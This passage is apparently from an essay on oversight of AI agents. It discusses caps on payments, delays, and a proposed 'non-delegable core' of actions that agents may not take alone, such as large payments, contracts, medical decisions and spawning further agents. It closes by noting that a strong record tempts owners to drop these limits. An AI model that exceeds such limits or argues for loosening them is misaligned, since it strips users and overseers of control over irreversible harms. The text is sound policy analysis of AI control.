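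A cap limits the size of a loss, not its probability. Valente would let users set a maximum size for any irrevocable payment an agent makes. The total also needs a cap, because an agent limited to $100 per payment could still spend $990,000 in 10,000 payments of $99. Knight Capital had no such limit on its total position. Caps work for money, which can be divided into small amounts, but not for secrets, since one email may reveal everything.

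A delay, such as holding a payment for a day, applies the economists' argument to a single action. Like the ten-minute hold on outgoing email, it helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, so delays are most useful alongside a second source of information, such as a message to the account holder.

Excluding some actions from delegation outright comes closest to the argument's conclusion. Valente calls for a "non-delegable core" of actions that agents may not take alone, however capable they are and even if the user consents. At a minimum, this core would include irrevocable payments above the user's threshold, legal and contractual commitments, irreversible medical decisions, and public statements with serious legal or reputational consequences. In a reply to a reader, Valente adds the creation of further agents.

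Valente's main reason for excluding agents from the decisions that define people's lives is that people should make those decisions themselves. This reason would exclude even an agent that never made a mistake. The exclusion therefore does not depend on verification, as the argument's conclusion requires, but only for readers who value making these decisions themselves this highly. Someone who cares mainly about results could reasonably prefer a reliable agent.

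The boundaries of the core also need revision. Buying a book online is a contractual commitment, so a literal reading would prohibit an agent from routine shopping. And although the user's consent is not supposed to matter, a user could set the payment threshold so high that it excluded nothing. A narrower list based on the size and permanence of the potential loss would fit the four premises better.

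All these limits are hardest to keep when the system works well. Bara notes that oversight becomes harder to justify as an AI system becomes more capable, although the consequences of not having it also grow. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of failure per action has about a 90 percent chance of completing its first 100,000 actions without a failure. Its owner could then cite a perfect record as a reason to remove the limit, even though the next million actions would still have a 63 percent chance of including a failure.
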